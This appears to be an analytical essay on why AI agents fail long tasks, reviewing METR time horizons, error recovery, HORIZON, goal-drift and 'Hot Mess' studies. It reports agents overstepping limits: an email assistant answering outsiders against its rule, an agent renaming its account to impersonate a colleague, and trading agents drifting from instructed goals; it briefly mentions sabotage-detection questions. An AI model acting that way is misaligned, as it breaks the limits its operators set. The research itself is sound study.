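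The formula also leaves out repairs that make things worse. *The Ineliminable Anchor* notes that asking AI models to reconsider can make them change correct answers, and recommends recording both the errors a system fixes and the correct answers it spoils. An agent that gets one step in a hundred wrong and repairs 90% of its errors has a 50% length of 693 steps. If it also spoils one correct step in a thousand, its 50% length falls by about half, to about 348 steps.

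### Longer tasks with no new knowledge

In the illustration, a system gets ten times as far without learning anything about its subject. This supports the view that long tasks test one shared capacity.

Sinha and colleagues' adding task is an example of this. The AI models were given all the numbers and knew which ones to add, so the task required neither planning nor knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best of those that answered without reasoning first, fell below a 50% chance of a perfect record within 15 turns. When the models had to add a long list in one turn, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage four steps, while R1, the version of it that reasons first, managed over 100 and GPT-5 managed over 2,100. The task was no broader at 2,100 steps than at four, so GPT-5's result shows that it can do one kind of step very reliably.

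Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this much further with Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system asked small AI models for each move again and again until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a model gives the right answer with probability p, and there is only one wrong answer it might give, the vote picks the right one with probability

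1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

If each vote had a 99% chance of being correct, requiring a three-vote lead before accepting a move would give about a 34% chance of completing every move without a mistake. Requiring a four-vote lead would raise that to about 99%. The system finished with no errors, but it had to split the work into single moves, and this result doesn't show whether agents could split up less tidy work the same way.

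Voting only works if the AI model is right more often than wrong. If p is 40% and an answer needs a lead of four votes to win, the right answer wins about 16% of the time, which is worse than not voting. Correction can turn a skill a system mostly has into one it can use thousands of times in a row, but it can't supply a skill the system lacks. A system's horizon could therefore grow tenfold through better recovery alone, without any change in the range of steps it can do.

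The ability to recover from errors might still carry over from one kind of work to another. If it did, a system that learned to repair its mistakes in software could do longer tasks in every field whose steps it already knew. Duan and colleagues' data provide a little evidence about this, though only within individual runs. After repairing one error, agents repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. They repaired 51.7% of all errors, so success with one type didn't seem to help with the others. Some types of error may be easier to repair than others, and errors late in a run leave less time for repairs, but one would still not expect this result if recovery were a single ability.

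### Do the demands level off?

If an agent catches every error and each step creates less than one step of repair work on average, its total work averages a fixed multiple of the original task, so it can finish a task of any length given enough time. A small difference in ability can decide whether an agent meets this condition. At an error rate of 1%, an agent that catches every error and takes 99 steps per repair will eventually finish any task, although it takes on average 100 times as many steps as the task would without errors. If its repairs take 105 steps, it has only a 50% chance of ever finishing a task of about 730 steps.

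The illustration therefore allows for the "infinite" horizon that Kwa and colleagues say an AGI would have by definition, though such a system could still have limits on what it can do. They also point out that a horizon doubling on a fixed schedule never becomes infinite, so if anyone builds such an AGI, growth must at some point become faster than exponential.

An infinite horizon requires success to stay above the stated rate however long the task is. In the formula, this is impossible with any constant rate of unrepaired errors above zero. For example, one unrepaired error per million steps lowers the chance of success to 50% after about 693,000 steps. The rate of unrepaired errors has to fall as tasks get longer, or reach zero.

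People may come closer to this than AI agents do. Ord found that the success rate of the people METR timed fell more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply about 6% at twelve hours, but their success rate there was still above 20%. One explanation is that people are better at going back and fixing mistakes. Another, which Ord offered, is that the graph combines people of different ability. If weaker people fail early and stronger people carry on, the average success rate falls slowly even if each person has a constant failure rate.

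If an AI agent fails at a constant rate, its 80% horizon should be about a third as long as its 50% horizon. METR estimated in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of little more than an hour and a 50% horizon of twelve hours, a ratio of about a tenth. The model's failure rate may fall as tasks get longer, but the low ratio could also arise because METR's collection mixes easy and hard tasks of the same length, or because a few failures on trivial tasks flattened the curve.

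Daniel Kokotajlo's 2023 view that skill at half-hour tasks would soon extend to much longer ones is a stronger version of the claim that the demands of tasks level off as they get longer. He forecast that systems would go from tasks of 2,000 seconds in 2026 to no limit in 2027. Only one of his two reasons concerns the demands of long tasks. The other was that systems at that level would speed up AI research and so lead to better systems sooner. Progress past half an hour could therefore be rapid even if each further doubling of length remained as hard as the last.

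METR's time horizons passed 2,000 seconds with o1 and have kept doubling every few months, with no sudden jump to unlimited length. This doesn't settle the question, because Kokotajlo was talking about systems that can do nearly all intellectual tasks that take 2,000 seconds, and METR's tasks are mostly software.

The case against levelling off is that some demands, such as coping with slow feedback, hardly appear until a task lasts weeks or months. A programmer can run a test in seconds, but a founder may need months to find out that nobody wants the product. Kwa and colleagues found that AI models often had trouble telling whether their solution was right when they had no easy way to check it, and agents in *ASIWorld* did much worse when no error message prompted them to act. In the illustration, slow feedback makes repairs take more steps as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent discovers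 its errors so late that each repair takes a tenth as many steps as the whole task. At an error rate of 1%, it reaches the threshold when the task is 1,000 steps long, even if it catches every error.

Some work also requires learning on the job. Kwa and colleagues note that a new employee can take from a few weeks to more than a year to get up to speed, and their own tasks are designed to require little background. Current AI models mostly stop learning when training ends. In *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey of methods for teaching models new things after training, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a general system would have to keep improving after release. Updating a model is difficult because new training can damage what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Developers can instead leave the model unchanged and give an agent files of notes and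 reusable skills. If such notes work well enough, learning on the job may depend mainly on memory and organisation.

Long projects also involve other people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. A new employee would probably have noticed the problem within the hour and asked someone else.

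Someone who believes that demands level off can reply that these problems also occur in short tasks. Asking a colleague a question takes five minutes, and the agent failed at it. METR's early tasks involved no other people at any length, so they can't show that working with people becomes a problem only after a month. Learning is harder to dismiss, because nobody can learn an unfamiliar business in half an hour. But a system may have to meet that demand only once, since one that can learn a new job in a month shouldn't need a different ability to keep doing it for a year.

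Ngo also thought that the demands would eventually level off, but at about a year rather than Kokotajlo's half an hour, because he expected longer projects to break down into smaller parts. Testing this directly would take many very long tasks and people to attempt them, and Kwa and colleagues warn that success on realistic tasks of that kind is often too complicated for a program to judge. It would be easier to give agents half-hour tasks that involve late feedback, an unfamiliar system or an unhelpful colleague. If they handle these well and still fail month-long projects, the longer projects demand something that the short tasks don't.

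## Why do AI agents fail long tasks more often than short ones?

AI agents might fail long tasks because length itself is hard to handle, or because long tasks tend to contain other difficulties. If agents fail mainly because they lose track of the plan or can't repair their mistakes, the time horizon measures abilities that could help in any field. But if they fail because the long tasks in METR's suite happen to need rare skills, a longer horizon mostly means that a system has acquired those skills. Five explanations have been proposed, and more than one could be true.

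### Five explanations

Long tasks may need more judgment, or taste. A one-minute programming task might be to write a ten-line function, which is easy to check. An eight-hour task involves design decisions, and a month-long project usually involves finding out what somebody wants. An AI system with poor taste would do worse as tasks got longer, even if it never lost track of what it was doing. Taste is useful in many fields, and real long projects require more of it, so this pattern isn't just a result of how METR picks tasks. But a system without taste would also fail ten-minute tasks such as picking the best of five designs, so task length is an odd way to measure taste.

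Long tasks may need more specialised expertise than short ones. METR doesn't want a ten-hour task to be ten one-hour tasks stuck together. Many of the long tasks that meet this condition are cryptography or machine-learning problems, which need know-how that is hard to find with a search engine. If this explanation is right, the length effect is largely a by-product of how tasks are chosen, and a system whose time horizon grew because it had learned cryptography would be no better at bookkeeping.

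Long tasks give an agent more chances to fail, because a small risk of failure at each step adds up. Reliability is a general ability only to the extent that it covers different kinds of steps, and a system might be very reliable at editing files but unreliable at clicking buttons. Tasks that take people longer don't necessarily take an agent proportionally more steps. In early 2025, agents did tasks that take people one to two hours in about ten actions.

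Long tasks may put a model in situations its training didn't cover, which was one of Ngo's reasons for expecting length to matter. On a task that takes a person sixteen hours, an agent can produce tens of millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Most of the runs it was trained on are probably far shorter. If the record of its work is full of mistakes, the model may also continue in the same style and make more. These problems would hurt performance on long tasks in every field, but training on longer runs might fix them without teaching the system anything new about planning.

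Finally, long tasks require better use of time and resources. A person can write a short script without a plan, but someone with eight hours to improve a machine-learning model has to decide how long to spend on each experiment and when to drop an idea. AI systems often misjudge how long they have been working and persist with approaches that aren't producing results. This explanation is the most clearly general, because a lawyer or a builder has to make the same decisions.

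Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | What we should see if it is the main cause |
|---|---|
| Judgment | Agents also fail short tasks that need judgment, and do better when the instructions spell out what is wanted |
| Expertise | Agents fail the same tasks on every attempt, and the right manual fixes the problem |
| Random failure | Attempts at the same task fail at different points, and the risk of failure is about the same in every hour |
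| Unfamiliar territory and earlier mistakes | The risk of failure rises as a run goes on, especially after a mistake |
| Time and resources | Agents give up early or repeat what has already failed, and a clock or a budget helps |

### Does the risk of failure rise or fall?

METR's fitted curve implies that the risk of failure per hour falls as a task goes on, which bears on the two explanations that make predictions about risk. Take a system with a four-hour horizon and a slope of 1, so that its chance of success on a task of t hours is 1 / (1 + t/4). The risk of failure per hour for a run that hasn't failed yet is the rate at which this chance falls divided by the chance itself, which is 1 / (t + 4). That is 25% per hour at the start, 12.5% at hour four and about 6% at hour twelve. The risk falls throughout the task for any slope of 1 or less. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons of roughly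 a fifth of the 50% horizons, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.86, so the risk falls for the real models too.

A falling risk counts against the idea that runs get worse as they go on, but it doesn't rule it out, because the curve compares different tasks instead of following a single run through time. The average risk across a mix of tasks can fall even if the risk on each task is constant. Suppose an agent fails once in ten hours on average on the half of the tasks that suit it, and once an hour on the other half. The average risk at the start is 0.55 failures per hour. After four hours, nearly all the surviving runs are on the tasks that suit the agent, and the average risk is about 0.12. Ord offered the same explanation for why people's success rates fall slowly, with a mix of people instead of tasks. This mix of tasks also fits the expertise explanation, since an agent that lacks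 the know-how for a task is likely to fail it early.

Extending the same task avoids this problem. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, from April 2026, does this with a benchmark called HORIZON, which has more than 700 tasks in four domains: using websites, running commands on a computer, querying databases and controlling a simulated robot. HORIZON measures a task's length by the fewest actions an ideal agent would need. Buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a website has a length of eight, however many actions an actual agent takes. The benchmark lengthens tasks in two ways. For commands and databases, it inserts extra steps that the agent can't skip, such as another permission check or filter. For websites and the robot, it joins several independent tasks.

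GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 attempted the tasks three times at each level of extension. Their success rates held steady or fell gradually over the first few extensions, then dropped sharply to near-total failure. If the risk of failure were the same for every part of a task, success rates would fall fastest at the beginning. For example, an agent with a 90% chance of completing each part would succeed at 90%, 81%, 73% and 66% of tasks with one to four parts. A plateau followed by a sharp drop means that the risk rises as the task goes on, as it would if agents were hampered by unfamiliar situations, overloaded memory or their own earlier mistakes.

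Success collapsed after very few extensions on website tasks, held up longer on command and database tasks, and fell steeply from the start with the robot. If a shared capacity for sustained work were the only limit, tasks with the same number of parts should be about equally hard in every domain. But the individual parts were not equally hard, and joining independent tasks may test something different from inserting steps into one task. The comparison between domains is therefore weaker evidence than the shape of the drop within each one.

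### What goes wrong in long runs

HORIZON also sorts failures into seven types. Four arise during the run and made up 72.5% of the labels: misreading the environment, misunderstanding the instructions, planning badly and building on earlier mistakes. The other three, running out of memory, forgetting a constraint and making false assumptions, come from limits of the agent's design and made up 27.5%. An AI model assigned the labels. On a sample of 40 failures, two human experts had an agreement score of 0.61 with each other, and the AI model had a score of 0.84 with one of them. A score of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

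The researchers conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. Their main text breaks down failures by domain rather than by length, so it doesn't show this directly. The 72.5% also includes misunderstood instructions, which are just as possible in a two-step task, so it isn't the share of failures due to lost coherence.

Two of the seven types of failure look the same from outside but need different fixes. An agent that exceeds its memory has lost information. In an example from *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, an agent changes file permissions after the software has cut the early messages about who owns which files. An agent that forgets a constraint still has the information but ignores it. The paper describes an email assistant told never to answer people outside the organisation. After hundreds of turns of routine internal mail, it answered a polite enquiry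 from an outsider, although the rule was still in the text the model was working from. Better summaries would help an agent that has lost information, while the email assistant needed a reminder of the rule.

Kwa and colleagues' tally of failed attempts also provides some evidence about time management. In it, o1 repeated failed actions far less often than GPT-4 but more often gave up too early. If managing effort were a single skill, we would expect o1 to do better on both. Perhaps o1 had learned to abandon approaches that weren't working without learning to look for another one.

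### Starting from a spoiled state

Researchers can also test an agent's coherence by giving it a goal and seeing whether it abandons that goal when tempted. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built a stock-trading simulation for this purpose and found some goal drift, or movement away from the instructed goal, in every agent they tested. They traced part of the drift to agents increasingly copying patterns in their own record as it grew longer, as the explanation about unfamiliar territory predicts.

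*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. The agent manages a fund and is told to maximise profit, while stakeholder messages and market news press it to favour companies with low emissions. The drift score is the fraction of the money in the wrong stocks. Over 30 steps, every model except the old GPT-4o-mini stayed at zero apart from small fluctuations. This is evidence against the idea that agents commonly lose sight of a goal, at least for simple goals and runs this short.

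Next, the researchers let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 steps and had another model take over for ten more. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which hadn't drifted on their own, now mostly made the drift worse. Models that reason before acting resisted better, as they did in Sinha and colleagues' adding task, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. Each model had ten runs, and most models' results varied a lot between runs.

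In a harder version, the instructions told the agent to minimise emissions as a first step, then switch to pursuing profit once it passed a threshold. GPT-4o-mini completed the first phase but didn't switch. When other models took over after the 32-step version, most worked out the correct goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but didn't sell the inherited environmental stocks. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio within ten steps. Recognising the correct goal without undoing earlier mistakes is a clear example of weak recovery with reasonably good coherence.

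Unclear instructions explain some of the drift. Menon and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, one of which stated explicitly that the agent must use its whole budget, including stocks it already held. GPT-5-mini struggled with the vaguer version but followed the goal consistently with the explicit one. Most other models changed little. GPT-5-mini's trouble partly fits the judgment explanation, because the vaguer version left the agent to guess what the fund's owner wanted.

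The same study casts doubt on whether goal-keeping is a single ability. In a test of whether models obey the fund's original instructions over a contradictory later message, Qwen3-235B did best after the two GPT-5 models, yet it was prone to inheriting drift. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning did worse on that test but were less prone to inheriting drift. A second simulation, in which the agent ranks patients in an emergency room, showed that the effect of an inherited history depends heavily on the environment.

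An agent in ordinary use would seldom inherit another model's mistakes in this way, so the takeover results are better evidence of whether models can recover than of how often they need to. Longer simulations of a single job are closer to ordinary use. In Backlund and Petersson's Vending-Bench (2025), for example, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. Menon and colleagues cite it as evidence that models differ greatly in how well they follow a complex goal over a long period. These differences don't show why models fail, however, because a model can lose money by pricing badly as easily as by losing track of its goal.

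### Do agents fail differently each time?

An agent that lacks the expertise for a task should fail in much the same way on every attempt, whereas random failures should vary from one attempt to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *The Hot Mess of AI* to study a different question, whether very capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

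They ran each model at least 30 times on most questions and split its error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. The researchers defined error-incoherence as variance divided by error, so it runs from 0, when the model makes the same error every time, to 1, when the error is all inconsistency. For a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is A, the numbers work out like this, using squared differences, one of three versions of the measure that they tried:

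| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A 40% of the time, and B, C and D 20% each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.6 |
| A 90% of the time, and B 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge exams, repairs to real software and questions about safety. Error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions in every setting. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, though they were right about as often. Software repairs with more actions than usual showed the same pattern.

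This result favours random failure over missing expertise, but the way error-incoherence is measured weakens that evidence. The measure counts the difference between success and failure as inconsistency, so the model in the bottom row of the table has the highest score even though it always makes the same mistake when it fails. A high score shows only that an agent's results are hard to predict, not that it fails at a different point each time.

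The word "incoherence" caused most of the argument that followed. *The Horizon Gap* uses "coherence" in the more usual sense of actions staying consistent with one evolving picture of the goal and the plan. An agent that faithfully followed a different sensible plan on every attempt would be coherent in this sense, but it could still have high error-incoherence if some of the plans didn't work. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that the "Hot Mess" paper switched between the two meanings. He pointed out that a model with a tiny variance and a bias a thousand times smaller would count as very incoherent, though it would hardly ever fail, and that a broken model that gave the same answer to everything would count as coherent.

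RobertM also disputed the claim that larger models are often more incoherent. For the Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly only on the hardest. He was much less critical of the finding about task length, which he thought the paper could honestly have reported. In comments on RobertM's post, members of the research team accepted that the word "incoherence" had confused people and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. They said they hadn't studied whether errors within a single run are related, which is what matters for an agent that has to recover from its own mistakes. They stood by their results and described the link between task length and error-incoherence as extremely robust.

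The finding may reflect long reasoning in general rather than the models. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that a short chain of reasoning can plausibly support only a few of the possible answers to a question, while a long chain can support more of them. Answers reached by long reasoning would then vary more, whoever did the reasoning. The comparison of attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out. The same may be true of software repairs, since a longer run includes more points where two reasonable people would do different things.

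Another objection, made in *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, is that the aggregate measure combines failures with different causes and remedies. If this is right, even a robust rise in error-incoherence wouldn't show whether agents need better memory, better recovery or steadier steps.

### Half an hour of work without taking a step

If task length measured only sustained work, a system that couldn't take any steps should have a time horizon of almost nothing. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (September 2026) comes close to testing this. CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The researchers told GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, to answer immediately without planning or checking, and it wrote no reasoning. They used 37 sets of questions with estimates of how long each question takes a person, and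 fitted the same kind of curve that METR uses.

Their best guess was a 50% horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. The measurement is rough because Astra got at least 98% on ten of the 37 sets, and the questions are mostly too short to show where it starts to fail. Fitting the curve to the 31 sets of short-answer questions gave an estimate of hours with no upper limit. The researchers therefore added imaginary sets of long questions and assumed that Astra would fail all of them:

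| Imaginary sets added | Median estimate of the 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to no upper limit |
| Three, at 4, 8 and 16 hours | 43 minutes | 10 minutes to 5.1 hours |
| Ten, from 2 to 96 hours | 23 minutes | 8 minutes to 1 hour |

A commenter objected that the assumption contradicts the fitted curve, which predicts some success on long questions. The reply was that a curve fitted to nearly perfect scores isn't informative, and that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, so it must fail some long ones too. That seems reasonable, but the answer then depends heavily on how many imaginary failures one adds. The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar figure, 30 minutes, using only mathematics. The 80% horizon was just over a minute, so Astra is far from reliable at half-hour questions in this mode.

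Astra couldn't go back to correct a mistake in its answer, write notes, or change its plan after seeing a result. Its ability to answer questions that take a person many minutes therefore didn't come from error recovery or coherence over many actions. A horizon of half an hour can come partly from how much a model can do in one go, so not every minute of a long horizon is evidence of sustained work. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had an estimated horizon of three minutes on the same kind of test, so this single-answer ability seems to have grown several times over without any error recovery.

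Some chained work happens inside the model. On a set of questions that require looking up a fact, using it to look up another and so on, Astra had perfect accuracy on chains of up to ten links, while GPT-5.5 got 63% of the set right. Astra's score on competition mathematics also rose by 12 percentage points when the question was followed by a meaningless list of 500 numbers, which seems to give the model room to do more computation before it answers.

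A model manages half an hour without any steps and an agent manages twelve hours with them, but the difference can't be credited entirely to sustained work, because the models and the tasks both differ. The twelve-hour figure is for Claude Opus 4.6, which is not the model behind the half-hour figure. METR's longer tasks are software projects in which an agent has to run things to find out what happens, while the September test mostly asks for exam answers, puzzle solutions and judgments about written material.

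Astra's horizon depended heavily on the choice of questions. It was about 15 seconds on KenKen, an arithmetic puzzle in which each deduction depends on others, and 2.6 hours on questions about whether another agent's recorded actions amount to sabotage. The median over the sets that gave usable estimates was two to three minutes. The long horizon on the sabotage questions probably reflects quick reading, since a person may need hours to read a long record that a model takes in at once. Running one model on one set of tasks, with and without steps, would make the subtraction meaningful.

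### How much of the length effect do coherence and recovery explain?

Kwa and colleagues' tally has the highest figure, with about three-quarters of failures attributed to poor plans, giving up early or repeating failed actions. But agents also fail short tasks through poor plans. These problems explain why long tasks fail more often only if they become more common as tasks get longer, and the tally doesn't compare tasks of different lengths.

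Tests that keep the kind of work fixed come closer to isolating the effect of length. Agents fail more often as HORIZON's tasks get longer, and the models Sinha and colleagues tested lost count in a task that required only addition. The extra steps in these tests are mostly of a familiar kind, so gaps in expertise or taste can explain very little of the decline. Problems with coherence, memory and handling earlier mistakes probably explain most of it. The takeover experiments suggest that several recent models are worse at recovering from mistakes than at keeping to their goal.

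In METR's suite, longer tasks also differ from shorter ones in other ways, so problems with coherence and recovery probably explain a smaller share of the failures there. Claude Opus 4.6 passed some research problems every time and failed another every time. Unsteady work would produce a mixture of passes and failures on each problem, so expertise or some other difference between the tasks must matter a good deal. As models become steadier, such all-or-nothing results should become more common, and coherence and recovery should explain a smaller share of the failures.

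The harness is the software around the model that runs the agent's loop, stores its notes and handles retries. According to *The Horizon Gap*, the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, and the harness often limits the length of task an agent can finish. How much of the ability to do long tasks belongs to the model and how much to the harness is still an open question. Researchers could measure the effect of holding the work together by giving a model a harness with better notes and checks but no information about the subject. Any increase in the model's horizon, the length of task it can finish, would come from holding the work together, because its knowledge and taste would be unchanged. If the same harness tripled the horizon in both software and bookkeeping, that would be good evidence that the missing ability is a general one.

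## Is a task that takes a person longer a harder task for AI?

METR's curve uses human time the way educational testing uses the difficulty of a question. If longer tasks weren't harder for AI systems, the curve would be flat and a time horizon would be meaningless. The measure therefore works only if human time predicts how often agents fail. The argument from task length to general ability also requires that longer tasks be harder because they take more sustained work.

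### The evidence from METR's own tasks

Kwa and colleagues tested the prediction in their 2025 paper by comparing each task's success rate, averaged across all their models, with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. A straight line accounted for about 83% of the variation between tasks (R² = 0.83), a correlation of about −0.91.

That is a very strong relationship, but part of its strength comes from how it was calculated. Averaging over models smooths out cases where one model happened to be good at one task. The tasks also range from one second to about thirty hours, a factor of about 100,000, and a range that wide strengthens the correlation. Children's shoe sizes, for example, predict reading ability well across ages four to sixteen but hardly at all within one school class. Similarly, task length is a much weaker guide to whether a four-hour task is harder for AI than a two-hour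 one.

Kwa and colleagues also scored their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as scarce resources, novelty and a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. Success rates rose similarly over time on messy and tidy tasks, so messiness affects how long the horizons are more than how fast they grow.

METR leaves out tasks that are only many short tasks in a row. Suppose a person needs six minutes to tidy up one file. Tidying a hundred files would take ten hours, but the last hour would be no harder than the first. If METR counted this as a ten-hour task, an agent that can only do six-minute tasks could be given a ten-hour horizon, and a task designer could double that horizon by adding another hundred files.

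### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Task length can correlate strongly with difficulty for AI over the whole range of lengths and still make little difference within part of it. Two Berkeley statisticians, Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, found such a part in October 2026 when they reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and the results of 26 AI systems.

METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, so each tenfold increase in length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated how hard each task is for AI mainly from the results. They used item-response theory, the statistical method behind many school exams, which estimates the difficulty of tasks and the ability of systems together. A task that only the strongest systems pass gets a high difficulty estimate, and a system that passes tasks most others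 fail gets a high ability estimate.

They then fitted a spline to the relation between difficulty and human time. A spline is a smooth line made of curved pieces joined end to end, so it can be steep in one place and flat in another. They let it rise or stay flat, but never fall. In their preferred version, the computer alternates between estimating the difficulties and refitting the spline until the two agree.

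The spline was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so in METR's suite a 30-minute task is barely harder for an AI system than a 2-minute one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system succeeds at 50% of three-minute tasks and 47% of thirty-minute tasks, so its 50% horizon is three minutes. A new version that does three percentage points better on everything has a horizon of thirty minutes, which looks like a large jump on METR's chart. Another tenfold increase, from thirty minutes to five hours, would require a much larger improvement in success rate, because the spline is steep over that range.

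Nguyen and Fithian tested their fits by leaving out about a fifth of the 79 families of related tasks at a time and predicting the missing results. Both versions of their method beat the straight-line approach on all 12 scores, though often by a small margin. Most of the gain came from systems of GPT-4's generation, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The fits nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the flat stretch affects how we should read the chart's results for older systems more than for current ones. METR had already written in its January 2026 note that a spline of this kind would be better than its own curve. One reason it gave for not using one was that it wanted its methods to be easy to understand.

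The ability scores from item-response theory don't need to be converted into minutes or hours, yet after rescaling they match METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² of 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons do. METR's chart may therefore show each system's overall ability on the suite, with human time used to label the axis. The chart can still track progress, but it gives little reason to think that the systems improved by getting better at handling long tasks in particular.

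Length also leaves a lot unexplained about particular tasks. If the straight-line fit were right and each attempt were independent, a system's attempts at a given task would all pass or all fail about 60% of the time. The actual figure was 83%. Something other than length, such as whether the system knows the right technique, seems to determine many outcomes before an attempt begins. This makes it fairly unsurprising that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on some research problems and failed every time on another.

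Jonas Moss argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) that these differences between tasks of the same length make METR's 80% horizons about ten times too long. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task of typical difficulty, and that half of all one-hour tasks are harder than that and half are easier, by the same amount on the curve's scale. If its chance is 95% on the easier tasks and 47% on the harder ones, it succeeds on 71% overall. The average falls below 80% because a harder task can lower its chance by up to 80 points, but an easier one can raise it by at most 20. Moss treated the human times as exactly known, which they aren't.

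### How sure are the human times?

Kwa and colleagues used 558 human attempts from HCAST, the main source of their longer tasks, and 286 of them succeeded. METR's task lengths come only from the successes. If one person finishes a task in two hours and two others give up after four, METR records two hours, the same as for a task that everybody finishes in two hours. Most people would say the first task is harder.

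David Rein of METR agreed with this in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. He said that a skilled person's failure is information about a task's difficulty, and mentioned survival analysis, a method from medical research for patients whose final outcome is not yet known. Applied to tasks, it would treat someone who gave up after four hours as needing more than four hours. But he thought METR would need more people per task to use it well.

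When ErnestScribbler's November 2026 robustness check took failed attempts into account, the tasks turned out to be longer than METR had recorded. Systems that complete them therefore get credit for longer work, and the horizons rose by 28 to 47%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%, which is modest given how wide they already were.

METR (2026) expects another correction to work in the opposite direction, estimating in March that allowing for random error in the human times might cut 50% horizons by about 30%, with a possible range of 0 to 60%. Random error weakens the measured relation between task length and success, which flattens the fitted curve and makes it extend further toward long tasks. The two corrections might roughly cancel, but nobody has shown that they do.

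METR has no valid human times for 29% of its tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead. Its November suite relies on estimates even more, since Newsroom America describes the added long tasks as estimated to take people far longer. An estimated time is someone's opinion of how big a job is, and that opinion may already reflect how hard the job seems.

A task's length also depends on who does it, as the gap between METR's contractors and its maintainers showed. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticized METR for basing its results on a very small and biased sample of its peers. Some bias of this kind is unavoidable, but if it changed the length of every task by the same proportion, the same tasks would still rank as longer.

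### Thousands of ordinary job tasks

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT (2026) tested the relation between length and difficulty on a much wider range of work. They took more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in their jobs, gave 41 AI models examples of these tasks, and collected over 60,000 ratings from workers with experience of the job. The workers also reported how long each task takes a person. An answer counted as a success if the worker thought a manager would accept it without edits.

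The models succeeded 60% of the time on average, and a tenfold increase in task length lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data, it was four times as steep. A system with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 43% chance at a ten-hour task on the MIT curve and a 25% chance on the refitted METR curve. The refit appears to combine the models in METR's data, and for a single model the chance falls further, to about 12%.

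Mertens and colleagues found that longer tasks were clearly harder for AI in about half of the 22 job families, and found no reliable relation in the rest. The effect was strongest in personal care and in architecture and engineering. Legal work had the lowest success rate of any family, at 49.8%, yet longer legal tasks were no harder than short ones. The legal sample had only 600 ratings, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

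The MIT curve was also shallow for computing and mathematical jobs, so METR's focus on programming doesn't fully explain why its curve is steeper. Mertens and colleagues considered other explanations. Removing the shortest tasks from METR's data hardly changed the steepness of its curve. Workers' mistakes about how long tasks take would flatten the MIT curve, but their estimates would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap.

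A better explanation is probably that the MIT tasks weren't long for the AI models. Each model got all the information it needed in one message and wrote one answer of at most 700 words. Suppose an analyst takes two days to report on why a shop is losing customers. Most of that time goes on getting the sales figures, talking to staff and discarding wrong ideas. If someone hands over the figures and the staff's comments, only an hour's writing remains. The workers' estimate of two days would still be correct for a person doing the whole job. The study is therefore good evidence that a task's length needn't make it hard for AI, but weak evidence about how an agent would do on the whole two days' work.

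When success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer, a small improvement in success rate produces a very large increase in time horizon. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the implied task length at a fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than on METR's chart. Yet over more than a year, the best models' success rate on 1.5-hour tasks rose only from about 60% to just over 70%. Both figures describe the same improvement, but Mertens and colleagues prefer the success rate because the time horizon is so sensitive to small changes. The same thing happened in the flat part of Nguyen and Fithian's curve.

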